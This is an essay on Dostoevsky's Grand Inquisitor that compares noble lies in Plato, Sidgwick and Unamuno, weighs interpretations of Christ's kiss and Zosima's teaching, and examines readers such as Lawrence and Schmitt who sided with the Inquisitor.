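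The idea that rulers may lie for the good of the ruled goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC. Socrates, who is designing a just city with some friends, wants its citizens to believe that they grew inside the earth and that a god mixed a metal into each of them. Those fit to rule have gold in them, soldiers have silver, and farmers and craftsmen have iron or bronze. He expects people who believe this to defend the land as their mother and accept their place in the city. Glaucon, one of the friends, doubts that the first citizens would believe it but thinks their descendants might.

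Plato's rulers also make sacrifices. They own no land or gold and eat together like soldiers in a camp. When another friend objects that they won't be very happy, Socrates answers that he wants to make the whole city happy, not just one class. But he hopes that the rulers will believe the story too. He also thinks there is some truth in it, because people do differ in natural ability, whereas the Inquisitor thinks his own story about heaven is completely false. In Plato's city, a bronze child of golden parents has to become a farmer or craftsman, and a golden child of farmers can become a ruler.

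The Inquisitor might have done better to copy Plato, who hoped that the rulers themselves would believe the noble lie. If the Inquisitor brought up the next guardians to believe in heaven, they could be as happy as everyone else, and nobody would have to suffer for the secret. He never considers this, perhaps because guardians who really believed in Christ might obey him and stop giving people permission to sin.

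The first lie in Plato's city also leads to a second. Later in the *Republic*, the rulers decide who should have children with whom, and they rig the lotteries for partners so that people they consider inferior will blame bad luck when they don't get one.

### Sidgwick and Government House

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, thought that a good person might sometimes have to keep moral truths from the public. He was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by how much happiness they produce for everyone. In the passages reprinted in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a handout for a philosophy course, he accepts that following ordinary rules, such as the rule against lying, generally makes people happier. But he thinks that breaking them sometimes does more good, and that a few careful people may be able to recognize those cases, though others who tried to copy them would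 do harm. He concludes that it may be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do "in the face of the world". He adds that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Sidgwick contrasts lying with celibacy. Philosophers can safely announce that anyone may stay single, because most people will want to marry anyway. If they announced that anyone may lie when it does good, people would grow less reluctant to lie and would soon lie even when it did harm. The legal philosopher David Luban calls Sidgwick's position "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

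The English philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residence of a British colonial governor. He had in mind a small elite that runs a society on principles most of its people don't share. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick against Williams in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They say that anyone who judges actions by their consequences seems bound to accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Singer gives a mild example. He says that if people give up on morality altogether when they hear that they must make real sacrifices for the poor, it is better to ask less of them. The Inquisitor likewise thinks Christ should have asked less of people.

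De Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that somebody who thinks only happiness matters can't rule out every secret in advance, and the Inquisitor can use the same argument. But Sidgwick wants to hide a few exceptions to a largely shared morality because of the society he lives in, and he thinks a community of enlightened utilitarians could discuss them openly. The Inquisitor wants to permanently hide the truth about his people's most important beliefs.

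Sidgwick would also have made a poor guardian, since he published his secret doctrine in *The Methods of Ethics*. The book went through five editions in his lifetime, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*. In 1869 he resigned his fellowship at Trinity College because he could no longer honestly profess the religious beliefs it required. He and his wife Eleanor thought that life after death was a vital support for morality, much as the Inquisitor thinks people need heaven to be happy. But the Sidgwicks looked for evidence of an afterlife, and spent years investigating psychic phenomena.

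### The priest who can't believe

The Spanish writer Miguel de Unamuno, in *Saint Manuel, the Good, Martyr* (*San Manuel Bueno, mártir*, 1931), portrays a much more sympathetic keeper of the secret. Don Manuel is the parish priest of a village beside a lake. He chops wood for the poor and makes balls for the boys to play with. When he meets a half-frozen child whose father has sent him up the mountain for a cow, he sends the child home and fetches the cow himself. When about a thousand villagers recite the Creed together in church, he falls silent at the words about life everlasting and lets their voices hide his silence.

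Angela, who narrates the story, learns why from her brother Lazaro, an unbeliever who has come home from America. Don Manuel has persuaded Lazaro to take communion for the village's sake, and has admitted that he doesn't believe either. He says the truth is "perhaps something terrible", and that simple people couldn't live with it. He would rather give them opium, so that they can sleep and dream. Don Manuel sleeps badly and is tempted to drown himself in the lake.

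Don Manuel never uses force. He refuses to help a judge get the truth out of a prisoner because the truth might lead to the man's death. He didn't invent the villagers' faith, and he knows them one by one. After his death, Lazaro tells Angela that there are two kinds of dangerous men. The first kind believe in the next life and torment people to get them there. The second believe only in this life and take away people's consolation for the sake of some future society. Like the first kind, the Inquisitor burns people, but he shares the second kind's disbelief in a next life.

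Still, Don Manuel may be wrong about what the villagers could bear. Only Lazaro and Angela learn the truth from him. Lazaro was already an unbeliever, and he works devotedly for the village until his death. Angela weeps all night but goes on helping Don Manuel, and past fifty she still lives in the village, unsure what she believes. Unamuno, who poses as the editor of her memoir, says the villagers wouldn't have believed a confession anyway, because they went by what their priest did rather than what he said. If he is right, the secret wasn't protecting them.

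Don Manuel's wish to keep people dreaming affects more than their religion. When Lazaro suggests founding a Catholic farmers' union, Don Manuel declines to take part, though he wouldn't stop anyone else. He suspects that if everyone became comfortable, they would only feel the tedium of life more strongly. A union might have got the villagers cheaper loans, and they never learn why their priest didn't help them start one.

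### Could the guardians say it openly?

Philosophers who object to secret rule often appeal to a publicity condition, which requires that rulers be able to state their principles openly to the people they govern. Kant proposed a version in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), holding that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The guardians' principle is that they may tell people anything about God and the afterlife that makes them happier. If the guardians announced this, their promises about heaven would no longer comfort anyone.

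The condition can allow a secret if rulers can openly defend the rule that permits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who plan a surprise operation against the local mafia. They can't announce the date, yet the operation isn't unjust, and they can openly defend a general rule that lets them keep such dates secret. American officials do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because the public can still debate the rule that allows them to refuse.

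The Inquisitor might also announce only that rulers should do whatever makes people happy. That principle is probably vague enough to pass Kant's test, and Sidgwick's doctrine might pass in the same way. The test is therefore useful only if rulers must state their principles specifically enough for people to see what they are agreeing to. People can agree to stay ignorant of something. A patient may ask her doctor not to tell her how long she has to live, but she knows what kind of information he is withholding and can change her mind.

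The Inquisitor would say that nobody explains everything to children, but he expects his people to stay children until they die. Parents who tell a child about Father Christmas, by contrast, expect the child to find out at seven or eight, and most children forgive them.

In *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defending the view that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Don Manuel seems to feel the lack of such a justification. He asks Angela to absolve him "in the name of the people", and she does, but neither of them can ask the people. In his last words to the village, he begs forgiveness for any harm he may have done "unwittingly and without knowing it", but doesn't mention what he did on purpose.

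### Who could correct them?

After Don Manuel dies, the bishop starts the process of having him declared a saint and plans to write his life as a sort of manual for the perfect parish priest. Angela gives the bishop plenty of information but leaves out Don Manuel's unbelief, which the bishop never suspects. Other priests may then model themselves on a false account of Don Manuel. The bishop can't judge whether Don Manuel was wrong to hide his unbelief, because he doesn't know about it.

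The guardians would have the same trouble on a much larger scale. If they misjudged how much bread people needed, people would go hungry, and some of the guardians might notice. But if they were wrong to think that people couldn't bear the truth, nothing would reveal the mistake, because the people would never be told. New guardians wouldn't help much, because the old ones would choose people who already agreed that the secret was necessary.

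### Happy and wronged

Suppose the lie works and nobody ever finds out. People can't complain about a lie they don't know of, so the Inquisitor can't take their silence as consent.

A recent widow tells Don Manuel that she wants to die and follow her husband. He tells her to stay alive so that she can commend her husband's soul to God. He may well save her life, and if any lie is justified, this one has a good claim to be. But suppose she lives for another forty years and prays for her husband every evening. Don Manuel has given her a purpose that he thinks is empty, and she might have chosen another if she had known what he thought. She is no less content, but like the wife who never hears of her husband's second family, she has been wronged without feeling it, because she has lost the chance to decide for herself what to live for.

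Don Manuel could also have told her the truth a few years later, when she was stronger. He chose not to, and the guardians intend never to tell anyone.

When Angela's mother is dying, Don Manuel gets Lazaro to promise to pray for her, although Lazaro doesn't believe in prayer. Angela later wonders whether her brother lied so that their mother could die content. He tells her that he has prayed for their mother every day since. Lazaro could make his promise true by keeping it, but the guardians can't do the same, because they promise people heaven.

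## Do Christ's kiss and the rest of the novel answer the Inquisitor?

Christ is the only person in Seville who knows what the guardians are hiding and isn't afraid of them, so he is the person best placed to answer the Inquisitor. Instead of replying, he kisses him. Dostoevsky then spent the summer of 1879 writing a longer answer, which he feared would not be good enough.

### A prisoner who won't argue

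The Inquisitor rules out an answer before he begins, saying that Christ may add nothing to what he has already said. But he soon badly wants one. He twice orders Christ to "speak", and Christ's "mild eyes" upset him. "Be angry," he says. "I don't want Thy love, for I love Thee not."

Anger from Christ would suit the Inquisitor much better than the kiss, which expresses the love he has just refused. He has already imagined the Last Judgment, when he will point to his millions of happy children and dare Christ to condemn him. If Christ were angry, the Inquisitor could rehearse that scene and feel like the defender of the weak against a harsh God.

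Victor Hugo wrote an angry Christ, according to *The Grand Inquisitor*, a 1954 essay in *Partisan Review*. The essay speculates that Dostoevsky saw Hugo's version as a symptom of Western pride. It describes the silent kiss of Dostoevsky's Christ as "a meek exit" and as very Russian.

Alyosha says that the poem praises Jesus before he hears about the kiss, so he must find the praise in the Inquisitor's own speech. The Inquisitor accuses Christ of respecting people too much, refusing to buy their obedience and wanting them to love him freely, and many people would take these accusations as compliments.

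After the kiss, the Inquisitor lets Christ go but still believes his own argument, and nothing suggests that he stops burning heretics.

### What the kiss could mean

Many readers take the kiss as forgiveness. The Inquisitor has challenged Christ to judge him, and Christ doesn't. In "Rebellion" Alyosha says that Christ can forgive everyone for everything, and Christ seems to be doing that here. But Ivan has already objected that nobody may forgive a torturer on a child's behalf. His objection seems to apply here too, because the Inquisitor burned almost a hundred people the day before and nobody in the cell can forgive him on their behalf.

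Other readers see Christ's response as a refusal to compel. He could break the lock by a miracle or crush the old man in argument, but he leaves him to decide what to do. The Inquisitor has said that hardly anyone can rely on "the free verdict of the heart" at the great moments of life. Yet he lets his prisoner go, though he could not have justified this to his guards, and so briefly behaves as Christ hoped people would. This reading fits the scene well, but it doesn't explain the kiss, since silence alone would have left the Inquisitor just as free.

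The kiss may also express compassion for one unhappy man. Ivan says that Christ walked among the crowd with a smile of "infinite compassion", and the Inquisitor, who is almost ninety and has told nobody else what he thinks, is probably the loneliest person he meets. Ivan also mentions the old man's "bloodless aged lips", which make him seem close to death.

The Inquisitor shudders after the kiss and begs Christ never to come back, which he would have no reason to do if he had won. A few readers think that Christ concedes, and he might well give that impression, since he never disputes a word and leaves when the Inquisitor tells him to.

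Koppel (2012), in *The Grand Inquisitor and the Problem of Evil in Modern Literature*, calls Christ's kiss both a kiss of salvation and a Judas kiss, after the disciple who identified Jesus to the soldiers by kissing him. She means that a person loses command of his own identity at such a moment and experiences this as betrayal. The Inquisitor's shudder partly supports this reading, though Christ, unlike Judas, does not hand anyone over to be arrested. Koppel also argues that the kiss is "fundamentally apolitical" and can address only the individual.

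The best guide to the meaning of Christ's kiss is the kiss that Alyosha gives Ivan a few minutes later. Ivan has just said that he won't renounce the formula "all is lawful", and has asked, "will you renounce me for that, yes?" Alyosha gets up and kisses him. He hates the formula, but he is telling Ivan that he won't renounce him for it. If Christ's kiss means the same, then Christ doesn't renounce the Inquisitor, even though he rejects his idea.

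On this reading, the kiss responds to the Inquisitor personally but doesn't refute his argument. It doesn't show that most people can bear freedom, or that free people can feed themselves. At most it counts against his low opinion of human beings, because a cardinal who has burned heretics for years shows mercy when nobody forces him to.

### Hannah Arendt on pity and compassion

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt uses this scene in *On Revolution* (1963) to help explain why the French Revolution turned to terror. She distinguishes compassion from pity, which people often confuse. Compassion, in her sense, is feeling another person's suffering as if it were one's own, and one can feel it only for particular people. Pity is being sorry for people from a distance, and one can feel it for millions at once.

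In Arendt's terms, Christ feels compassion and the Inquisitor feels pity. Pity makes the Inquisitor eloquent, because anyone who is sorry for mankind in general has to talk in generalities. People who feel compassion say little, because they respond directly to a face or a gesture. Arendt compares Christ's silence with the stammer of Billy Budd, the sailor in Herman Melville's story who strikes an officer dead when he can't get out a word to answer the man's false accusation. She sees an inability or an unwillingness to argue in both.

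Arendt was much harder on pity. *Against Pity* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2018) explains that pity depends on there being a class of unfortunate people, and that Arendt accused the revolutionary leader Robespierre of glorifying the poor to justify his own lust for power. The Inquisitor likewise needs people to be weak, because if they grew strong, he would have nobody to pity and no reason to rule. Arendt wrote that pity, when people treat it as the source of virtue, has "a greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself". Dunn (1990) quotes this alongside Hugo's line "Out of an excess of love, they abhor", which describes the revolutionaries who killed out of pity.

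But Arendt didn't think Christ had a better policy. She held that compassion removes the distance between people, which politics needs because it is where they talk and bargain. She concluded that compassion is politically "irrelevant and without consequence". Lykins (2021), in *Dostoyevsky and the Defense of Compassion*, quotes this passage and argues that Arendt misrepresents Dostoevsky, who thought that people can communicate suffering and that compassion is political.

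The conversation in the tavern supports Lykins on communication. Ivan talks about children neither brother has met, and within minutes Alyosha wants a general shot. Someone who felt like that might well campaign to change the law. But Christ doesn't campaign for anything in Seville. He frees none of the Inquisitor's other prisoners, and one awaiting the stake would have good reason to agree with Arendt that the kiss had no consequences.

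### The answer Dostoevsky promised

Dostoevsky didn't mean the kiss to be his whole answer. On 10 May 1879 he wrote to his editor Liubimov that he expected to refute Ivan "triumphantly" (*New Letters of Dostoevsky*). Nine days later he was more cautious in a letter to his friend Konstantin Pobedonostsev, a senior official who soon took charge of the Russian Church for the tsar. He called the refutation "not a direct, not a face to face" one. An English volume prints this letter with Dostoevsky's *Letters to His Wife*.

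Pobedonostsev admired the Inquisitor chapter but found it alarming. Brown (2021), in *D.H. Lawrence, the Grand Inquisitor, and Fascism*, quotes him saying he kept waiting for "a rebuff, objection and explanation". She adds that Russians later nicknamed him the Grand Inquisitor.

Dostoevsky replied on 24 August that this was exactly his worry. He had meant Book VI, "The Russian Monk", as the reply to the Inquisitor, and he asked, "will it be a sufficient reply?" It set an opposite view of the world against the Inquisitor's propositions "in an artistic picture" instead of answering them "point by point". He expected people to shout that the monk's teachings were absurd. He admitted that they were in the everyday sense, but thought them right in an inner sense.

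Within two days of Dostoevsky's death, Pobedonostsev told a friend that the novelist had conceived Zosima "according to my instructions". *Pobedonostsev His Life and Thought* gives good reasons to doubt this. The letters do not mention the novel before May 1879, and Dostoevsky had probably been planning Zosima since 1878, when he visited a famous elder, Father Amvrosii, at his monastery. Pobedonostsev did supply a book on monks' funerals.

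Dostoevsky told Liubimov that Zosima's part would be "not a sermon, but a story". He wanted it to "compel people to admit" that an ideal Christian is possible and near at hand. He said he shared Zosima's opinions but would have expressed them in a different style. He also said the Inquisitor's chapter confronted the would-be saviours of mankind with the question of whether they despised or respected people.

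### Zosima's teaching

Zosima begins to answer the Inquisitor long before Ivan tells his poem. Early in the novel a rich widow, Madame Khokhlakov, asks him how she can be sure of life after death. He says that "there's no proving it, though you can be convinced of it" through active love, which means helping the people around her day after day. She says she dreams of nursing the sick, but that an ungrateful patient would put her off at once. Zosima tells her about a doctor who loved humanity more the less he loved anyone in particular. The doctor could imagine dying for mankind, but he couldn't share a room with a man for two days without hating him for eating slowly or blowing his nose. Zosima tells her that "love in action is a harsh and dreadful thing compared with love in dreams."

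The doctor has the same trouble as Ivan and the Inquisitor, but Zosima treats it as a lack of practice rather than proof that people are vile. Active love also lets him help people without taking over their lives. A peasant woman comes to him because her little son, the last of her four children, has died. When it doesn't comfort her to hear that the boy is with God, Zosima tells her not to be comforted but to go on weeping, and to return to the husband she has left. The Inquisitor's guardians would want to cheer her up as fast as possible. They would also promise her heaven, as Zosima does, but without believing in it.

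Zosima also teaches that everyone is guilty before everyone else. He learned this from his brother Markel, who told their mother before he died at seventeen that "every one is really responsible to all men for all men and for everything". As a young officer, Zosima hit his orderly in the face until the man bled. He woke the next morning ashamed, remembered what Markel had said, and bowed to the ground to ask the orderly's forgiveness. In a duel that same morning, he let his opponent shoot first, then threw away his own pistol and apologised.

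The Inquisitor also says that he takes other people's sins on himself, which can sound like Zosima's teaching. But when the guardians take on a man's sin, they tell him that he no longer has to think about it. Zosima wants each person to accept more responsibility without relieving anyone else of theirs. He once urged a respected citizen to confess to a murder he had committed fourteen years earlier, for which the police had arrested a servant who then died. The man hesitated for weeks and one night came back meaning to kill Zosima. When he did confess in public, nobody believed him, and he died within days, saying that he felt joy for the first time in years. A guardian could have ended his suffering on the first visit by absolving him, but then the man would never have told the truth.

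Zosima's advice on judging criminals sounds like a comment on the scene in the cell. He says that nobody can judge a criminal until he recognises that he is just as guilty himself, and that it is best to suffer for the man and let him go without reproach. Even "if, after your kiss, he goes away untouched", Zosima says, one shouldn't be discouraged, because the man's time will come, and if it doesn't, somebody else will understand in his place. So Dostoevsky had thought about a kiss that changes nothing and didn't regard it as a failure, though most people would still want a court to stop the criminal from offending again.

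Alyosha objects in the tavern that Ivan's idea of freedom is not the Orthodox one, and Zosima explains the difference. Zosima says that modern people think freedom means having more and more desires and satisfying them quickly, and so they become slaves to their habits. He knew a "champion of freedom" who was so wretched without tobacco in prison that he nearly betrayed his cause to get some. Zosima thinks people become free by mastering themselves through fasting, prayer and obedience.

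Zosima therefore half agrees with the Inquisitor, who also says that people will sell their freedom for bread. Zosima's remedy is self-mastery, but the Inquisitor achieved that in the desert and ended up despising everyone who couldn't. Without active love, self-mastery may make others like him.

Obedience to elders is also a problem for the novel's answer to the Inquisitor. A disciple gives up his will entirely to his elder, and the narrator warns that this practice can lead to "Satanic pride" and bondage as well as to freedom. In theory only the elder can release him. Zosima uses that power to tell Alyosha to leave the monastery, live in the world and marry, whereas the Inquisitor never plans to release anybody.

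### Smerdyakov, Ivan and the schoolboys

Dostoevsky also answers the Inquisitor through what happens to people who live by Ivan's ideas. Smerdyakov, the valet, is probably old Karamazov's illegitimate son. When Ivan first came home, he took an interest in Smerdyakov and encouraged him to talk philosophy. On the evening after the tavern, Ivan finds he loathes him and can't say why. Smerdyakov hints that something may happen to their father if Ivan goes away, and after Ivan leaves, Smerdyakov kills the old man.

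Two months after the murder, Smerdyakov tells Ivan that Ivan is the real murderer and he was only the instrument. He says he did it mainly because Ivan had taught him that "all things are lawful", and because he took Ivan's departure as consent. He has let a cleverer man decide what is right, as the Inquisitor says weak people long to do, so the Inquisitor could fairly claim him as evidence for his view of human nature. But Smerdyakov also shows how dangerous the Inquisitor's remedy is, because he thinks a sin is allowed if the right person permits it, and the guardians mean to teach this to everyone.

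Ivan breaks down soon after he learns that Smerdyakov killed his father. A shabby devil visits him in a hallucination and teases him about a promising young author who wrote a poem called "The Grand Inquisitor". Ivan turns crimson with shame and forbids him to speak of it. The next day he tells the court about Smerdyakov and says that he himself was to blame. The judges think he is mad, and by then he nearly is. The jury convicts his brother Dmitri, who is innocent.

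Dostoevsky took care to make Ivan's illness believable, and told Liubimov that he had consulted several doctors. Ivan's collapse shows that he can't live by his ideas, because he has a conscience and feels guilty of a murder he didn't commit, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false. The Inquisitor might say that Ivan proves his case, since freedom of conscience has wrecked a very clever man, and that the jurors, who were free to decide, reached the wrong verdict.

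One incident on the night before the trial counts against both Ivan and the Inquisitor. On his way to see Smerdyakov, Ivan knocks a drunken peasant down in the snow and leaves him to freeze. On the way back, having resolved to confess in court, he carries the man to shelter and pays for a doctor, spending nearly an hour on a stranger who can't thank him. The critic Konstantin Mochulsky, quoted in First Things' *Faith and Freedom*, says that Ivan only wears a "mask of love for mankind". That may be true of Ivan's speeches in the tavern, but it doesn't explain his care for the peasant. Ivan had thought that nobody could love his neighbour at close quarters, yet he does so as soon as he accepts his own guilt.

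Alyosha's story answers the Inquisitor on miracles. Bitter because Zosima's death has brought no miracle, he visits Grushenka, the woman his father and Dmitri are fighting over, who has been planning to seduce him. When she hears that his elder has died, she pities him and leaves him alone, and this small kindness does him more good than a miracle would have. That night he dreams of the wedding at Cana and sees Zosima among the guests. Zosima says he is there because he once gave a beggar an onion, and that many of the others also gave only one onion each. Alyosha gets up, in the narrator's words, no longer "a weak boy" but "a resolute champion". Cassedy is right that the Gospel connects faith with miracles more closely than this, but Dostoevsky is describing how Alyosha regains his faith.

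The onion is also Dostoevsky's best reply to the complaint that Christ cares only for the strong. In a folk tale that Grushenka tells, a wicked old woman once gave an onion to a beggar. An angel uses it to pull her from a burning lake, and it holds until she kicks away the other sinners clinging to her. Nobody had to live on locusts for years to join the feast, and almost anyone can give an onion. The Inquisitor would have to show that most people are too weak to do even that.

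The Inquisitor compares mankind to "little children rioting and barring out the teacher at school", and the novel has actual schoolboys among its characters. When Alyosha meets them, they are throwing stones at a smaller boy, Ilyusha, who throws them back and bites Alyosha's finger. Alyosha doesn't punish anyone. He gets to know Ilyusha's family, and over the next weeks he brings the other boys to visit, one at a time, until they are friends. After Ilyusha dies of consumption, Alyosha asks them to remember that they were once good to Ilyusha. The boys are weak, cruel and easily led, as the Inquisitor would expect, but they improve without anybody taking their freedom or lying to them.

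### Can one good life answer a claim about most people?

Zosima shows that a person can bear freedom of conscience and be happy. The Inquisitor never denied this. He allows Christ tens of thousands of strong followers, and he could count Zosima among them, along with the boys, if they grew up well, and anyone else who bore freedom. But then "strong" would only mean "bore freedom", and he would need a way to identify the weak before taking their freedom. As a young officer who beat his servant, Zosima would have looked weak.

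Dostoevsky's answer is therefore stronger against the claim that people are weak by nature than against the claim that most people are weak. The officer, Grushenka and the schoolboys all change, and people who can change in this way aren't permanently weak. But a novel can't show how common such changes are, however convincing its characters, because the novelist chooses them and decides what happens to them.

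Dostoevsky's letters suggest that he gave Ivan the better evidence. He told Liubimov that the stories about the tortured children had all "actually happened" and that he could show where. He drew Zosima from old Russian monks and the sermons of an eighteenth-century bishop, Tikhon Zadonsky, but he invented the events of Zosima's life. According to VoegelinView's *The Politics and Experience of Active Love in The Brothers Karamazov*, early critics, both liberal and conservative, thought Dostoevsky agreed with the Inquisitor.

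The French critic René Girard had a kinder explanation for this. According to Brown, he thought the story tempts critics to side with the Inquisitor, and so gives them the same freedom Christ does. A proof nobody could resist would be out of place in a book that praises faith freely given, but any author could excuse a weak argument the same way.

Zosima says least about peace and bread. He expects the rich to become ashamed of their wealth and the poor to forgive them, and he thinks this will happen in Russia first. Dostoevsky, who shared the hope, called it "boundless" and "naive". Zosima would answer a hungry man honestly and perhaps share his own bread, but he could not tell him when the poor would be fed.

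## Why have some readers concluded that the Inquisitor was right?

Dostoevsky had reason to worry about his answer, because some very able readers have sided with the Inquisitor. They are a minority. The literary scholar Catherine Brown's survey of responses to the chapter found that a large majority of critics place Dostoevsky with Alyosha and against the Inquisitor. A 2023 New Statesman article takes the usual view that the story is both a cry of suffering and a warning.

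Readers who say that the Inquisitor was right may mean that he is right about human nature, that he is right about how to rule, or that Dostoevsky secretly agreed with him. He could be right about human nature and wrong about how to rule, just as a doctor can be right that a patient will never give up smoking and still be wrong to secretly sedate him. Even if Dostoevsky did agree with the Inquisitor, they could both have been mistaken.

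### Lawrence changes his mind

The English novelist D. H. Lawrence had been rude about Dostoevsky for twenty years. In 1915 he compared him to a rat "slithering along in hate", and when he first read the Inquisitor's story he thought it was showing off. He changed his mind when his friend S. S. Koteliansky, who was translating the chapter as a separate book, asked him for an introduction. In that introduction, written about five weeks before he died in March 1930 and quoted at length in *Lawrence, Dostoevsky and the Last Temptation by Christ* (Brown, 2018), Lawrence found in the story "the final and unanswerable criticism of Christ". He said that each rereading depressed him more because it seemed more "drearily true to life".

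D. H. Lawrence thought that history had proved the Inquisitor right. As evidence that people still craved miracle, mystery and authority, he pointed to the radio, spiritualism and Russia, which "destroyed the Tsar to have Lenin".

Spiritualism is his best example, because the Inquisitor predicts that people will turn to witchcraft if nobody offers them miracles. But a mother who visits a medium to hear from her dead son has picked the medium herself and can stop going. The radio is a poor example, because a family in Leeds listening to a dance band may think it miraculous, but they aren't asking the BBC to tell them right from wrong. Russia as a whole did not choose Lenin either. His party won about a quarter of the vote in the election of November 1917, and he shut down the new assembly after one day.

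Lawrence also had his own reasons to despair. At the end of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* (1928), the gamekeeper Mellors writes that people could live happily on very little if somebody taught them that living and spending aren't the same thing, but he adds, "you can't do it". Mellors remains hopeful, but in the introduction Lawrence treats the failure as permanent.

### Money and life

By the weakness of the masses, Lawrence means "their inability to distinguish between money and life". For him earthly bread includes all property, and heavenly bread is whatever makes life "vivid and delightful". Even if Lawrence is right about this weakness, he hasn't shown that people can't bear freedom of conscience, as the Inquisitor claims. A miner who saves up for a piano that nobody in his house can play may be wasting his money, but he can still decide for himself whether to join a strike or report a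 friend to the police.

Lawrence wants "the elect" to take charge of the bread and hand it back "as if it were really the gift of life". He says loving people requires this, and that the Inquisitor is in this respect a Christian. This was surprising, because Lawrence had spent years attacking Christ for telling people to love everybody. Goodheart (1964) thinks Lawrence was shrewd to notice how close the Inquisitor comes to the Christian idea of one supremely gifted man who takes on a burden for all mankind. But the guardians intend to keep what they are doing secret, whereas Christ told his followers what he was doing for them.

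Lawrence's own example of Russia counts against his remedy. He calls Lenin "surely a pure soul" who wanted only to give people earthly bread, and says that even this disappeared from "wheat-producing Russia" because Lenin neglected heavenly bread. Brown connects the remark with the famine that followed the collectivisation of farms, but that famine came in 1932–33, after Lawrence's death. Lawrence was more likely thinking of the famine of 1921–22, which killed about five million people. It was caused partly by drought and civil war, and partly by Lenin's government, which had sent armed squads to take the peasants' grain. The government took charge of the bread to share it out, much as Lawrence wanted the elect to do.

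### Someone to bow down to

Late in the introduction, Lawrence changes his argument and asks whether the desire for miracle, mystery and authority is a weakness. He answers that a man's need for somebody to bow down to is "his strength", because it puts him in touch with a far greater life than he would have alone.

Brown thinks the introduction's claim that reverence does people good is an afterthought. It does contradict most of what comes before, where only a few people can do without miracle, mystery and authority and the rest need looking after. But it is also the best idea in the introduction, and many people who dislike the Inquisitor could accept it. A young violinist who reveres her teacher may practise harder and play better than she would without him. Alyosha gains something similar from Zosima.

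But if reverence makes people stronger, the Inquisitor has no reason to despise them. The violinist also needs a teacher who can really play. If he is a fraud, she may feel just as inspired, but she isn't in touch with anything greater than herself. The Inquisitor's people would likewise be revering men who secretly don't believe what they teach.

In Lawrence's own account, people don't need rulers to have heavenly bread. He describes the seed coming up, the company of other harvesters and the Easter kiss in old Russia, and says that the Bolsheviks "eat dead bread". Brown (2017), in *D.H. Lawrence and Ivan Karamazov's Grand Inquisitor's Christ*, points out that the tsar had no part in the Easter kiss. The peasants kissed one another, and they could enjoy the harvest without anybody collecting it and giving it back to them.

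### A wise ruler who burns nobody

Lawrence says the Spanish Inquisition "actually was diabolic", but he refuses to accept that this Inquisitor burned a hundred people. A man who could put such sad questions to Jesus, he argues, would have been "too wise and far-seeing" to do it. He blames Dostoevsky's perversity for putting a wise old ruler in an Inquisitor's robes. Alyosha objects to the character for the opposite reason, because he doubts that an Inquisitor could be so compassionate.

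Lawrence was sincere in praising rulers who pitied human weakness. He disliked political bullying wherever he saw it, and in his 1927 sketches of the ancient Etruscans he preferred them to the domineering Romans, whom he compared with Mussolini's Fascists. But pity doesn't reliably prevent cruelty, as Saint-Just's career shows. Lawrence's list of wise rulers who felt "a certain tenderness" for human weakness includes Darius, the Persian king, who boasted in an inscription on a cliff at Behistun that he had cut off a rebel's nose and ears, put out one of his eyes and impaled him.

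Lawrence doesn't explain what the elect should do with a farmer who won't hand over his wheat, or a preacher who tells people they can manage without the elect. Unless the elect use police against such people, they are only giving advice, and nobody has to bow to them. The Inquisitor has at least faced this question, and he answers it by burning opponents at the stake.

### Carl Schmitt and the Church as an institution

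Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German jurist, admired the Inquisitor for about sixty years. In *Roman Catholicism and Political Form* (1923), he argued that the Catholic Church understood human beings better than either capitalism or Bolshevism, which he thought were concerned only with controlling matter. He accused Dostoevsky of seeing every power as evil out of a "fundamentally anarchistic" instinct. Schmitt granted that power always tempts people to do wrong, but said that rejecting all earthly power "would lead to the worst inhumanity". According to Brown, the War on Terror has brought Schmitt a good deal of respectful attention.

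Schmitt is right that having no rulers can be worse than having bad ones. If the authorities in Seville gave up their courts and granaries because power corrupts, the best-armed men would soon take over. A widow whose neighbour had stolen her land would then have no court to turn to, and Christ's kiss would not help her.

But Schmitt's defense of offices does not cover the Inquisitor's fraud. Catholic teaching holds that a sacrament works even if the priest is a bad man, so the Church can survive an occasional unbelieving cardinal. It is harder to see how it could survive leaders who have secretly gone over to the devil and no longer believe in heaven. Such a Church would keep its buildings and ranks but lose the purpose for which Schmitt said people needed it. In 1923 Schmitt showed at most that someone must govern, which the Inquisitor's critics seldom deny.

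Schmitt later went further. In his afterword to *Der Großinquisitor* (2021), a German edition of the chapter, Ulrich Schmid describes a 1949 notebook entry in which Schmitt compares the Inquisitor with Thomas Hobbes. Schmitt thought Hobbes had made Christ harmless in politics while keeping him in the background to give the state some legitimacy. In 1980 Schmitt told the philosopher Jacob Taubes that the Inquisitor was simply right, and that anyone who couldn't see this didn't understand what a church was.

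The philosopher Helmuth Plessner agreed with the Inquisitor about human nature but wanted a very different kind of society. In *The Limits of Community* (1924), he openly admitted that the Inquisitor was "right". He thought people stood midway between good and evil and kept sinking towards the lower, so every society needed leaders who would restrict people's freedom. But he distrusted anyone, communist or nationalist, who wanted to merge people into one close community. He preferred a society in which ceremony, diplomacy and tact keep people at a respectful distance. Two colleagues who disagree about God, for example, can work together for years if neither asks the other about it, whereas in the Inquisitor's ant-heap they would have no private opinions to protect.

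### Did the real Christ refuse bread and miracles?

The Russian novelist and critic Dmitry Merezhkovsky objected in 1901 that the Inquisitor and Christ aren't really opposed. In Brown's summary, he thought Ivan had set two false Christs against each other. Both the Christ of the Gospels, who fed five thousand people, and the Christ of Ivan's story work miracles. Merezhkovsky thought the dislike of miracles came from modern scientific atheism and had nothing to do with Christ.

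The Gospels don't support the common reading that Christ cared about people's souls and the Inquisitor about their physical needs. Unlike the Inquisitor, Merezhkovsky didn't think people were foolish to want those needs met. He wanted a society that would nourish them spiritually as well as physically.

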